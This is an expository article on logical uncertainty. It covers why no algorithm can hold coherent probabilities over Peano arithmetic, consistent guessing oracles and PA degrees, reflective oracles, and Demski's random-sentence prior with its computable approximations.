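# Logical induction and consistent belief completion for bounded reasoners

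## Why no algorithm can hold fully coherent beliefs

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that a reasoner could settle by reasoning alone but has not yet settled. A mathematician who thinks the Riemann hypothesis is probably true has this kind of uncertainty, as does a programmer who has a program's source code but has not run it. Textbook probability theory instead deals with uncertainty about facts that thought alone cannot reveal, such as how a coin will land. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that runs a known algorithm. An observer may be unsure of the output because she did not see the input, or because she has not worked out what the algorithm does with it. In the second case, thinking longer helps even without new observations.

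No algorithm can assign probabilities to all mathematical sentences and respect both logic and the laws of probability. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to work around this limit. Some extend a set of axioms to a complete and consistent set of beliefs, by guessing or at random. Logical induction, from Garrabrant's group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats probabilities as betting prices and revises them as proofs arrive.

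### Theories, proofs and completions

Here, a theory is a set of axioms that a program can list, together with everything provable from them. The running example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. PA has infinitely many axioms because it includes a separate axiom of mathematical induction for every property its language can express, but a program can list them one after another.

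A proof is a finite list of sentences in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A program can check such a list line by line. It can also run through all finite texts in order of length and print the conclusion of each valid proof, so every theorem of PA eventually appears. But we cannot tell from the output whether a sentence that has not yet appeared ever will, and this causes most of the difficulties in this subject.

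A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence. A theory refutes a sentence if it proves the negation, and a sentence is independent if the theory neither proves nor refutes it. Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by Rosser in 1936, shows that PA has independent sentences if it is consistent. Adding one of them as an axiom produces a larger theory that also has independent sentences.

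A completion of a theory is a consistent extension that settles every sentence of the language as true or false. Every consistent theory has at least one completion, and a theory with an independent sentence has at least two, because the sentence can be true in one and false in another. For example, suppose a language has only two basic statements, A and B, and whatever "and", "or" and "not" can build from them, and the theory's only axiom is "A or B". Of the four ways to assign true or false to A and B, the axiom excludes the one in which both are false, and each of the other three gives a completion.

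### Coherent probabilities

Call an assignment P of non-negative numbers to sentences coherent if it obeys three conditions, which Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, states in nearly this form for a theory whose axioms have probability 1:

- Certainty: a trivially true sentence, such as "0 = 0", has probability 1.
- Equivalence: if the theory proves that X and Y are equivalent, then P(X) = P(Y).
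- Splitting: P(X) = P(X and Y) + P(X and not Y).

It follows that every theorem has probability 1, because it is equivalent to "0 = 0". Splitting "0 = 0" by Y gives P(Y) + P(not Y) = 1, so refutable sentences have probability 0. If the theory proves "if X then Y", then Y is at least as probable as X. This is because X is equivalent to "X and Y", so splitting Y by X gives P(Y) = P(X) + P(Y and not X).

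In the toy case, a coherent assignment spreads one unit of weight over three completions. Let p be the weight on "both true", q on "only A true" and r on "only B true", with p + q + r = 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the completions in which it is true, so P(A) = p + q and P(B) = p + r. Adding these gives P(A) + P(B) = 1 + p, which is at least 1. For instance, equal weights put both A and B at 2/3. Conversely, any coherent P determines the weights, since p = P(A and B), q = P(A and not B) and r = P(B and not A).

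No such weights exist for someone who assigns A and B probability 0.4 each, since p would have to be −0.2. She can also be made to lose money for certain. If she sells, at her own prices, one ticket that pays 1 if A is true and another that pays 1 if B is true, she collects 0.8, but the axiom guarantees that she pays out at least 1. Gamblers call such a combination of bets a Dutch book, and Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books in the 1920s and 1930s to justify the laws of probability.

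The coherent assignments are exactly the weighted mixtures of completions. The sentences of the language can be listed as S1, S2, S3 and so on. S1 splits the total probability of 1 into P(S1) and P(not S1), and S2 splits each of these parts again. After n sentences there are 2ⁿ parts, one for each way of calling the first n sentences true or false. The parts still add up to 1, and any combination that the theory refutes has a part of size 0. These splits form a tree, and an infinite path through it that never meets a refutable combination is a completion, because a contradiction would need only finitely many sentences and would appear at some finite depth. The size of each part therefore gives the total weight of the completions that agree with that combination, and a standard extension theorem of measure theory extends these weights to a probability distribution over completions. Conversely,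 any distribution over completions gives a coherent P, since each completion satisfies the three conditions (with probabilities of 0 and 1) and averaging preserves them.

Yuan states this theorem in terms of models, which are structures where the axioms hold. The sentences true in a model form a completion, so the two versions agree. Yuan tentatively attributes the theorem to the logician Haim Gaifman. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Gaifman's 1964 paper with first formalising the demand for coherence. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) builds on Gaifman's work and treats going from models to sentences as the standard way to construct such probabilities.

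Let Con(PA) be the sentence "no number encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, it proves each instance of this sentence (0 does not encode such a proof, 1 does not, and so on), so a coherent P gives every instance probability 1. But by Gödel's second theorem, PA does not prove Con(PA) itself. Some completions of PA therefore make Con(PA) false, and a coherent P may give it probability 1/2 or even 0. Gaifman considered an additional condition, which Hutter and colleagues also study, that the probability of an "all numbers" sentence must equal the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer finite conjunctions of its instances. Con(PA) would then have to get probability 1, but the three conditions above do not include this one.

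### Logical omniscience

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". A finite calculation settles whether this sentence is true, and PA can reproduce any finite calculation as a proof. If the sentence is true, PA therefore proves it, and also proves "if 1 + 1 = 2, then the digit is a 7". A consequence is never less probable than what implies it, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the sentence is false, she must give it probability 0, and in either case she must assign the right probability before doing any calculation.

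Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. No choice of weights in the mixture avoids it, because all completions of PA agree about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. Yet most people, if asked about that digit, would assign a probability of about 1/10 to each possible value. Yuan points out that this figure has little support. Nobody has proved that the digits of π occur equally often in the long run, and even a proof would not make this one digit random. Still, 1/10 seems a sensible probability to bet with.

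A coherent reasoner's probabilities can change only when she learns something her axioms don't already imply. If she believes PA and comes to accept Con(PA) as well, she can condition on it, which removes the completions of PA where Con(PA) is false and rescales the remaining weights. Computing a digit cannot change her probabilities, because she already gave the correct value probability 1.

### Good, Savage and Hacking

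In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1950) considers the claim that the millionth digit of π is a 7. He observes that his own theory, "in common with most other theories", allows this claim only a probability of 1 or 0, although 1/10 is natural for anyone who has to bet. This follows from his fourth axiom, which gives logically equivalent propositions equal probabilities. He suggests a substitute that begins "If you have seen that E and F are equivalent" and requires equal probabilities only then. Under the new axiom, a logical truth has probability 1 only once you have proved it, and when a set of beliefs leads to a contradiction, the right conclusion is that it is *now* unreasonable.

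I. J. Good saw this as a practical problem. Applied mathematicians often assume that a convergent sequence is near its limit because three successive terms are close together, and chess players also rely on propositions they have no time to prove.

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory of personal probability, raised the matter as one of cost. His remark opens Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, the reprint of a paper that the philosopher Ian Hacking published in that same year. A person who must stake money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit in order to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Garrabrant and colleagues also trace to Savage the positive half of the idea, that in the absence of better knowledge one should believe a mathematical claim to the degree that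 similar claims tend to be true. They add that this is hard to state formally. (Similar in what respect?)

Hacking weakened the requirement. As Garrabrant and colleagues summarize it, the rule that P(X) ≤ P(Y) whenever X implies Y applies only once someone has proved the implication. This removes the absurdity and permits a probability of 1/10 for the digit, but it also permits 0.99. A person who has proved nothing about the ten sentences "the digit is a 0", "the digit is a 1" and so on may give each of them 0.9. Once she has seen that exactly one of them is true, her probabilities must add up to 1, but she may still give 0.91 to the 7 and 0.01 to each of the others. A bounded reasoner needs guidance on what to believe before a proof is found, and the weakened rules only constrain beliefs afterward.

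### The impossibility proof

A reasoner cannot become logically omniscient about PA just by computing for longer. Suppose that PA is consistent and that some algorithm M computes a coherent P, at least approximately. Given a sentence X, M need only stop after finitely many steps, however many, and output a number within 1/4 of P(X).

Now write a program D that works as follows.

1. D obtains a copy of its own source code. Programs can do this by a standard construction, Kleene's recursion theorem.
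2. From the code, D writes down the sentence R of arithmetic that expresses "D returns true". Gödel's method of coding computations as numbers supplies such a sentence.
3. D runs M on R and receives a number m, which lies within 1/4 of P(R).
4. If m is at least 1/2, D returns false. Otherwise D returns true.

M always stops, so D does too. If D returns true, PA can verify its finite run step by step, so PA proves R. By coherence P(R) = 1, so m is at least 3/4 and D returns false, which is a contradiction. If D returns false, PA can verify that run as well, and since a program has only one output, PA refutes R. Then P(R) = 0, so m is at most 1/4 and D returns true, which is again a contradiction. Therefore M does not exist.

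The argument works with any precision finer than 1/2, not just 1/4. It depends on M having to handle all sentences, because a program could store a table of suitable probabilities for any finite collection. It also depends on PA being able to describe programs, since the toy theory with A and B has coherent assignments that are easy to compute. The argument uses M's answers only for programs that return true or false, and the task of answering correctly in just those cases is called consistent guessing.

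Suppose a computable reasoner revises her probabilities every day, and let Pₙ be her probabilities on day n. An algorithm computes each Pₙ, so the proof applies to each one separately. Her beliefs are therefore incoherent every day, no matter how long she keeps revising them.

### What remains possible in the limit

The proof does not rule out that the reasoner's beliefs approach coherence over time. A value is computable in the limit if an algorithm can approach it by successive guesses, even if it never indicates which guess is final. The classic example is whether a given program stops. No algorithm decides this for all programs, but one can guess "no" while the program runs and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, though an observer who still sees "no" after a million steps cannot tell whether it is final. The program D does not prevent this,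 because it can contradict only the guess made on a particular day, and the reasoner can run D later and correct herself.

A halting oracle is an imagined device that correctly determines whether any given program stops. A program with such an oracle can check whether a sentence is consistent with PA by using the oracle to determine whether a search for a refutation ever stops. It can then go through all sentences in order and keep each one that is consistent with PA and the sentences already kept. This computes a completion of PA, which is a coherent assignment that gives every sentence probability 0 or 1. An ordinary program can imitate this in the limit by assuming, on day n, that any program still running after n steps never stops. Each answer depends on finitely many oracle queries, and the imitation eventually gets all of those right.

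Some coherent assignments cannot even be approximated by an algorithm. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that this is true of the proposal by Hutter and colleagues. Garrabrant and colleagues require a method to be computable at least as a process of refinement, and they note that this requirement excludes the proposal.

Coherence in the limit is also a weak guarantee on its own. Suppose a program outputs a single number for the input 7. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner could be certain both that the output is 0 and that it is 1, correct herself only when she finishes the computation, and still be coherent in the limit. A good reasoner would notice much earlier that the two claims cannot both be true.

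### Two kinds of consistency

The proposals require different information about consistency, a word that covers two very different problems. One is whether a sentence is consistent with PA, that is, whether PA fails to refute it. No algorithm decides this. If one did, it could replace the halting oracle in the construction of a completion above and give a computable coherent assignment, which the program D rules out. A search through all proofs will eventually find a refutation of any sentence that is inconsistent with PA, but if the sentence is consistent, the search never ends.

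Propositional consistency is a much weaker property. It depends only on how sentences are built from "and", "or", "not" and "if". Everything else, including any sentence that begins with "for all numbers", counts as a single unit that may be true or false. A finite set of sentences is propositionally consistent if some assignment of true or false to the units makes every sentence in the set true. With k units there are 2ᵏ assignments, and a program can try them all, so propositional consistency is decidable for finite sets. But the number of assignments grows quickly, from about 10¹⁵ for 50 units to a 91-digit number for 300. Cleverer methods often do well in practice, but no known method always runs in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input.

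The propositional consistency test misses many contradictions. "Every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes" and "100 is not a sum of two primes" contradict each other in arithmetic, but they pass together because the test treats them as unrelated units. Even "1 + 1 = 3" passes on its own. The test improves as the reasoner proves theorems. Once she has proved "if every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, then 100 is a sum of two primes", she can add this sentence to the set, and the contradiction becomes propositional. Any set of sentences that is inconsistent with PA will eventually fail the test when combined with the theorems proved so far. A bounded reasoner can run this check every day, though it takes computing time.

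### Three test sentences

Three examples separate the proposals well, because the reasoner's ignorance has a different source in each.

The axiom "A or B" doesn't settle whether A alone, B alone, or both are true. Coherence requires that P(A) + P(B) be at least 1, but it doesn't determine how to divide the probability among these three cases. A method must choose a division, and since the axiom doesn't distinguish A from B, it is awkward if the result depends on which one the method considers first.

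The theory settles whether a very late digit of π, such as the 10¹⁰⁰th, is a 7, but the calculation is out of reach. Coherence requires a probability of 0 or 1, but we would want a bounded reasoner to assign about 1/10, unless there is a quick way to predict such digits that she ought to have found. Garrabrant and colleagues say they would distrust a reasoner who was almost sure, without grounds, that this digit is a 9.

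If PA is consistent, it cannot prove Con(PA), however long the reasoner waits. If PA also proves no falsehoods about which programs halt, it cannot refute Con(PA) either, so any probability from 0 to 1 for Con(PA) is coherent. A mathematician who relies on PA every day would presumably want a probability close to 1, which she would have to base on something other than the theorems of PA.

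## Completing a theory by consistent guessing

The halting-oracle construction of a completion follows a method of the Polish logician Adolf Lindenbaum, which works for any consistent theory. The method takes the sentences in order and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. If a sentence is inconsistent with them, the method adds its negation instead.

The procedure can always continue, because a theory that refuted both a sentence and its negation would already be inconsistent. The completed theory is also consistent, because any contradiction in it would have appeared at some finite stage.

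A program can list the sentences, write down their negations and record its choices. It needs the halting oracle only to test whether the next sentence is consistent with the theory so far.

For PA, Lindenbaum's completion is as hard to compute as the halting problem, so anyone who had it could use it to find out which programs halt. Diamondstone, Dzhafarov and Soare (2010), in *Π⁰₁ Classes, Peano Arithmetic, Randomness, and Computable Domination*, prove that always taking the first viable option yields something exactly as hard to compute as some set that a program can list. Jockusch and Soare (1972) report a theorem of Dana Scott and Stanley Tennenbaum that any completion of PA exactly as hard to compute as such a set is at least as hard to compute as the halting problem.

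But the recipe does more than coherence requires. When a sentence and its negation are both consistent with the theory so far, it always adds the sentence, which requires knowing that the sentence is consistent. A reasoner who would accept either one in that case can use a weaker oracle.

### The consistent guessing problem

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson named the weaker task in a 2011 blog post, *Rosser’s Theorem via Turing machines*. He wanted a proof of Rosser's incompleteness theorem that used only facts about programs. If a complete theory proved only true sentences, one could decide whether a program M stops by waiting for a proof of "M stops" or of "M runs forever". Rosser's theorem concerns theories that are merely consistent, and a consistent theory may prove "M stops" when M in fact runs forever. So this method of deciding halting fails, but the theory still solves an easier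 problem. Given a program M that returns true or false if it returns anything:

- if M returns true, answer true;
- if M returns false, answer false;
- if M runs forever, give either answer, but do give one.

This is the consistent guessing problem. A reader pointed out that Stephen Kleene's 1967 logic textbook contains much the same argument, so Aaronson describes his version as a popularization of Kleene's.

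A guessing oracle is an imagined device that solves the problem. Infinitely many are possible, since an oracle can give either answer for any program that runs forever. No algorithm can be a guessing oracle, because the program D from the impossibility proof would do the opposite of whatever the algorithm predicted. Unlike a halting oracle, a guessing oracle doesn't reveal whether its answer was forced, so if it answers "true", we know only that M will never return false.

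### From guesses to a completion

Suppose we have a guessing oracle and have already settled finitely many sentences. Let F be the set of these choices, and suppose PA together with F is consistent. Let X be the next sentence to settle.

1. Write a program that searches in parallel through the proofs from PA, F and X and through the proofs from PA, F and "not X".
2. Let the program return false if it first finds a contradiction from adding X, and true if it first finds a contradiction from adding "not X". If it finds neither, it runs forever.
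3. Ask the guessing oracle about this program, without running it.
4. If the answer is true, add X to F. If the answer is false, add "not X".

F stays consistent with PA at each step. Since PA together with F is consistent before the step, X and "not X" cannot both lead to a contradiction. If only X does, the program returns false, so the oracle must answer false and we add "not X". If only "not X" does, the program returns true, so the oracle must answer true and we add X. If neither does, the program runs forever and the oracle may give either answer, but F stays consistent with PA whichever sentence we add. We choose the sentence using only the oracle's answer, so we never need to learn which case holds.

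Repeating this for every sentence gives a completion of PA. Diamondstone and colleagues give this argument in terms of sets, where the oracle separates the cases that must be true from those that must be false.

They also show how to store any infinite sequence of bits in a completion. At every second step, they use Gödel's theorem to compute a sentence that PA and F together cannot settle, then add that sentence or its negation according to the next bit. Anyone with the completion can retrace the steps and recover the bits. Completions of PA can therefore be arbitrarily hard to compute, and the guessing oracle captures only the difficulty of the easiest ones.

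### From beliefs back to guesses

A completion of PA can in turn be used to answer every consistent guessing question. Given a program M, we check whether the completion contains the sentence "M returns true". If M returns true or false, PA proves the sentence or its negation, whichever is true, and the completion contains everything PA proves. If M runs forever, the completion contains either the sentence or its negation, and either answer is allowed.

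Coherent probabilities can be used for consistent guessing, just as a completion can. Suppose someone can compute a coherent P to within 1/4. To guess about M, she estimates the probability of "M returns true" and answers true if the estimate is at least 1/2 and false otherwise. As in the impossibility proof, the estimate is at least 3/4 when M returns true and at most 1/4 when M returns false, so she is right in both cases.

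So a coherent P yields a guessing oracle, a guessing oracle yields a completion, and a completion is itself a coherent assignment with probabilities 0 and 1. A reasoner can therefore be coherent about PA if and only if it can guess consistently. Particular coherent assignments may require more computational power, as Lindenbaum's completion does.

Logicians studied this level of difficulty long before Aaronson's post. Two oracles have the same degree if a program with access to either one can compute the other's answers, and a PA degree is the degree of some completion of PA. Diamondstone and colleagues prove six descriptions of these degrees equivalent, crediting Scott, Carl Jockusch, Robert Soare and Robert Solovay. One description is consistent guessing with the answers swapped. It uses a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every program, and the assigned value always differs from what the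 program outputs when run on its own code, if it outputs anything.

Another description uses trees, such as the tree of ways to call the sentences true or false one after another. We cut off a node at level n if a contradiction with PA turns up among the proofs that have fewer than n lines and use only the first n axioms. A program can draw the remaining tree level by level, and its infinite paths are exactly the completions of PA. A branch that contradicts PA can continue for an enormous number of levels before the contradiction appears. With a guessing oracle, we can avoid such branches by asking at each fork about a program that waits for one side to die out. This works for every infinite binary tree that a program can draw. A completion of PA is therefore enough to build a completion of any other consistent theory with listable axioms, including ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory (if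 they are consistent), even though ZFC proves far more than PA.

### Why guessing is easier than halting

With a halting oracle, one can do consistent guessing by checking whether M halts, running it if it does, and giving any answer if it doesn't. In the comments under his post, Aaronson asked whether consistent guessing is also enough to solve the halting problem. The computer scientist Andrew Drucker posted a proof that it isn't, withdrew it because he had missed a case, and later realized that the claim followed from published theorems.

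A fairly short proof runs through propositional logic. Suppose that some program R could decide halting with the help of any guessing oracle whatever.

1. A halting oracle cannot decide which programs stop when those programs may consult a halting oracle themselves. If it could, one of these programs could ask about its own fate and do the opposite.
2. Take any program N that consults a halting oracle. Replace each consultation with a run of R, and call the new program N′. It consults only a guessing oracle. Since R works with every guessing oracle, N′ stops with all of them if N stops, and with none of them if N doesn't.
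3. Describe the run of N′ in propositional logic. Use one unit for each possible oracle answer, one for each configuration that N′ might reach, and a unit H for "N′ stops". The axioms say that the oracle is right about every program that returns true or false, that N′ reaches its starting configuration, that each configuration leads to the next one (depending on the oracle's answer, where N′ asks for one), and that a final configuration implies H. A program can list all these axioms.
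4. If N′ stops with every guessing oracle, then H is true under every truth assignment that satisfies the axioms. By the completeness theorem for propositional logic, H then has a finite proof. If N′ runs forever with some guessing oracle, that endless run describes an assignment that satisfies the axioms and makes H false, so no proof of H exists.
5. A halting oracle can determine whether a search for a proof of H ever stops. It could therefore determine whether N stops, which contradicts the first step.

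The argument depends on a program being able to list the axioms for a guessing oracle. Whenever a program returns true, we can add an axiom that says so. The argument would fail for a halting oracle, because its axioms would have to include "M runs forever" for every M that does, and no program can list all of those.

This proof shows that no single program turns every guessing oracle into a halting oracle. The low basis theorem, which Jockusch and Soare published in a second 1972 paper, implies that some guessing oracles cannot be turned into a halting oracle even by a program written specifically for them. The theorem is that every infinite binary tree that a program can compute has a *low* infinite path. A path is low if a halting oracle can determine which programs stop when they can consult that path.

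Diamondstone and colleagues prove it by trimming the tree once for each program in turn. For program number e, they consider the nodes at which the program has not yet stopped, given the part of the path seen so far. If these nodes form an infinite subtree, they keep only that subtree, so program e runs forever on every remaining path. If the subtree is finite, they leave the tree as it is, since program e then stops on every remaining path. A halting oracle can tell whether the subtree is finite, because a search for a level without nodes stops exactly when the subtree is finite. Some path survives all the trims, and for each program, most of that path was not yet fixed when the halting oracle determined whether the program stops on it.

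Applying the theorem to the tree of completions gives a low completion of PA. If that completion could solve the halting problem, programs consulting it could do everything that programs with a halting oracle can do, so a halting oracle could decide which programs with a halting oracle stop. The diagonal argument in step 1 rules this out. Drucker mentions a stronger related result in the comments on Aaronson's post, that for any problem no algorithm solves, some guessing oracle doesn't help solve it. So a coherent reasoner must do something no algorithm can, but she doesn't have to be able to solve any particular uncomputable problem.

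### Coin flips do not help

Random guessing does not work, even though any answer will do for a program that runs forever. PA proves or refutes infinitely many sentences, and the chance that independent coin flips match the first n of them is 1 in 2ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. A cleverer program could search for proofs first, reuse its flips and correlate its answers. Even so, every program that guesses at random has probability zero of producing a complete set of correct guesses, by a theorem that logicians credit to Jockusch and Soare (also from 1972).

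The proof works by removing the randomness. Suppose a coin-flipping program succeeded with positive probability. By a theorem of measure theory, some finite sequence of opening flips raises its chance of success above 2/3. We fix those flips in the program. To guess about M, we simulate the program on all possible continuations in parallel until more than a third of them, by probability, have given the same answer, and we output that answer. Some answer must reach that threshold, because more than 2/3 of the continuations give an answer and there are only two possible answers. If M returns true or false, fewer than a third of the continuations give the wrong answer, so our output is correct. This would be a deterministic algorithm for consistent guessing, but no such algorithm exists.

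Probability zero still leaves room for exceptional sequences of flips. Diamondstone and colleagues cite a theorem about these: if a sequence passes every computable test for randomness and still allows one to compute a completion of PA, then it also allows one to solve the halting problem. A random sequence can help only by happening to contain the answers to a harder question. (One can still draw completions at random, but only with an oracle or as the limit of revised guesses.)

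### Reflective oracles

A guessing oracle answers questions about ordinary programs, but its rules don't cover programs that consult the oracle itself. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced a probabilistic relative that does cover them, the reflective oracle. The original motive was game theory, where two players who each predict the other by running the other's program would simulate each other forever. An oracle that both players can consult would break this loop.

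A query consists of a program T that may flip coins and consult the oracle, an input, and a threshold p between 0 and 1. In the version of *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), which treats programs with outputs 0 and 1, there must be a number q for each program and input such that

P(T outputs 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(T outputs 0).

The oracle answers 1 if p is below q and 0 if p is above q. If p equals q, it may answer at random. When T is certain to stop with an output, q is the probability that the output is 1. When T might run forever, the probability that it never stops can be divided between the two outputs in any way. A program that always returns 1 has q = 1, one that always returns 0 has q = 0, and one that always runs forever can have any q from 0 to 1. A query with p = 1/2 therefore gives a consistent guess, but one must record the first answer, because repeating the query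 might give a different one.

The oracle escapes the diagonal argument because it is allowed to randomize. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) consider the obvious attack, in which a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to produce a certain output, then does the opposite. Every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin flip. The program then produces each output with probability 1/2, so q equals the threshold, the only case where a random answer is allowed.

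The first existence proof used a fixed-point theorem and gave no way of finding such an oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), an earlier conference version of the work by Wyeth and colleagues, constructed a reflective oracle that is computable in the limit. It also proved that reflective oracles cannot in general serve as halting oracles. If they could, a program could use one to calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that the limit-computable oracle answers 1 to a query about the program itself. The program could then reliably do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, which it cannot do with a single random answer.

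In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues extended the limit-computable construction from two possible outputs to any finite number. They used it to find strategies, also computable in the limit, that get ever closer to being best responses to each other in any computable game, even when the players don't know which game they are in.

### The test sentences

For the axiom "A or B", consistent guessing can produce any of the three completions. If the reasoner considers A first, the oracle may answer either way. If it answers "true", B remains open. If it answers "false", B must be true, because adding "not B" would contradict the axiom. Lindenbaum's recipe is more predictable but no fairer, because it accepts whichever of A and B comes first in the list and then accepts the other. Both methods make the reasoner certain about questions that the axiom leaves open, and neither assigns intermediate values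 such as 2/3.

The completion gets the very late digit of π right because the parallel search for a contradiction would eventually end, which forces the oracle's answer even though nobody could carry out the calculation. A bounded reasoner doesn't get this benefit by approximating the completion. Suppose she imitates Lindenbaum's recipe by assuming, each day, that every search still running will run forever. If "the digit is a 0" comes first among the ten candidates in her list, she accepts it with certainty until a calculation refutes it, and never assigns it a probability of 1 in 10.

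The oracle may even answer false for Con(PA). If Con(PA) is independent of PA, the parallel search runs forever and does not constrain the answer. After a false answer, the completion contains "some number encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1" and, for each particular number, a sentence denying that it encodes such a proof. No contradiction follows, because a finite proof can use only finitely many of these denials. Aaronson calls a consistent theory that implies its own inconsistency "self-hating".

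Adding Con(PA) to the axioms before completing them prevents this particular error. But the enlarged theory cannot prove its own consistency either, so the oracle's completion may still include a denial of it. Some errors of this kind are unavoidable in any completion that is easier to compute than halting. PA proves "M stops" for every program M that does stop, so if a completion never contained "M stops" for a program that runs forever, one could decide halting by looking sentences up in it. Every completion easier to compute than halting therefore contains "M stops" for at least one program that runs forever, and assigns this false sentence probability 1, the same as "1 + 1 = 2".

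## Drawing a complete theory at random

Assigning truth values to sentences by independent coin flips almost surely contradicts some theorem of PA. A reasoner with a halting oracle can avoid this by picking sentences at random and discarding any that contradict PA or the sentences she has already accepted. The result is a completion of PA, though usually a different one each time. The chance that a given sentence is in the completion can then serve as its probability.

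*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) defines a prior of this kind. A prior is an assignment of probabilities made before any evidence comes in. Demski's is modeled on the universal prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s for predicting sequences of bits. Solomonoff's prior gives each sequence the probability that a universal computer prints it when fed random bits, so sequences with short programs get high probabilities. There are two problems with applying this prior directly to logic by numbering the sentences and letting the nth bit record whether the nth sentence is true. First, the prior doesn't depend on what the bits stand for, so it would leave some probability on the negation of a sentence that the reasoner has already accepted. Second, Solomonoff's programs print their bits in order, but a proof search doesn't find theorems in numerical order, and in general no program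 can sort them into that order.

### Demski's prior

Demski generates sentences with a random grammar that picks each symbol with a fixed probability. Variables and predicates carry numbers, which the grammar builds digit by digit. At each step it either adds one of the ten digits or stops, and each of these eleven options has probability 1/11, so every additional digit divides a symbol's probability by 11. Long sentences are therefore rare, but every sentence has a positive probability of being generated.

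Starting from a consistent theory such as PA, the process runs as follows.

1. Draw a sentence at random.
2. If it is consistent with the theory so far, add it. Otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability P(X) is the chance that X enters the theory at some point.

The process produces a completion with probability 1. As long as a sentence X is consistent with the theory so far, every draw has the same positive chance of producing X, so the process almost surely either adds X or reaches a theory that implies "not X". In the second case, "not X" stays consistent with the theory after every later draw, so the process eventually adds it. P is therefore a weighted mixture of completions, which makes it coherent.

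A sentence consistent with PA gets at least the probability that it is drawn first. The same holds for its negation if that is also consistent. So a sentence independent of PA gets a probability strictly between 0 and 1, whereas Lindenbaum's recipe and consistent guessing always give it 0 or 1.

Take the axiom "A or B", and suppose each draw produces A, "not A", B or "not B" with probability 1/4.

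- If A comes first, B remains open, and the next useful draw settles it either way with equal chances. "Both true" and "only A true" each gain 1/8.
- If "not A" comes first, the axiom forces B, and "only B true" gains 1/4.
- If B comes first, "both true" and "only B true" each gain 1/8.
- If "not B" comes first, the axiom forces A, and "only A true" gains 1/4.

In total, "both true" gets 1/4, and "only A true" and "only B true" get 3/8 each. P(A) is therefore 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8, and P(B) is the same. Each run considers one sentence before the other, but averaging over runs removes any advantage from the order.

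The value 5/8 depends on which sentences the process can draw. Suppose we add "A and B" and its negation to the four sentences, and make all six equally likely. The same calculation then gives each of the three completions probability 1/3, so P(A) rises to 2/3. Logic gives no reason to prefer either list, so a reasoner who uses this prior has to accept probabilities that depend partly on her choice of grammar.

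Step 2 requires a halting oracle, as Lindenbaum's recipe does. (A later variant, which *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes, checks only propositional consistency and needs no oracle.)

### Approximating the prior

An ordinary program can approximate P(X) by replacing the oracle with a proof search that gets more time on every run. Demski's version works like this:

1. Start with an empty list of sentences and a time limit t.
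2. Draw a sentence and add it to the list.
3. Search for a contradiction in the list for time t. If one turns up, remove the sentence just added.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list contains X or "not X", and record which.
5. Increase t and begin again with an empty list.

The estimate of P(X) is the share of runs that ended with X. Demski argues that it converges to the right value because every inconsistent list has a finite proof of its inconsistency. As t grows, the chance that a run ends with an undetected contradiction falls to zero, while the chance of a consistent run does not, and the later runs eventually outnumber the faulty early ones.

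No program can calculate how many runs are enough for a given accuracy. If one could, we could use it to compute a coherent P to within 1/4, and the program D from the impossibility proof shows that this can't be done.

Convergence alone is a weak guarantee. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein et al., 2016) points out that an approximation may give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it finds a proof.

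Demski expects his own approximation to behave better than that. If a proof is too long to find in time t, the approximation treats the sentence exactly as it would an unprovable one, so its estimate depends on how well the sentence fits the evidence, given the connections it has found so far. For instance, the probability of "for all x, φ(x)" would tend to rise as more of its instances turn out to be true. Demski adds that nobody can make this precise without further assumptions about the approximation.

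### Drawing programs instead of sentences

The original prior adds one sentence at a time, which is awkward for a reasoner who starts from pure logic and wants to treat PA as one hypothesis among others. Logicians proved in the 1950s that no consistent sentence in the language of arithmetic implies all of PA's axioms. So after any finite number of draws at least one axiom remains open, and a later draw can still contradict it. (With additional predicate symbols, a single sentence can imply them all.)

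Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues modify the prior so that each draw selects a program. They feed random bits to a universal computer, as Solomonoff did, and read its output as a possibly infinite list of sentences. If the whole list is consistent with the theory so far, they add it. Otherwise they discard it.

Some finite program, say k bits long, prints all of PA's axioms, and the first draw selects it with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ. If PA is consistent, the process accepts the whole list in one step, so PA as a whole has positive probability. Every consistent sentence also has a positive lower bound on its probability, because some finite program prints just that sentence.

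The modified prior has a computable approximation too. On day n it takes the first n axioms and runs 2ⁿ random programs for 2ⁿ steps each. It goes through their outputs in turn, discarding any that lead to a contradiction that has a proof of length at most 2ⁿ. It then calculates the exact probability that each sentence survives, over all possible values of the random bits. There are 4ⁿ bits, so a direct calculation on day 3 has to cover 2⁶⁴ cases.

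In return, the approximation assigns high probability to some theorems before it can prove them. Suppose a program T prints a sequence of theorems and reaches the nth one in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability the approximation assigns to the nth theorem on day n then approaches 1, however fast the proofs grow in length. For example, T might use a shortcut to print true sentences about the outputs of programs that take far too long to run.

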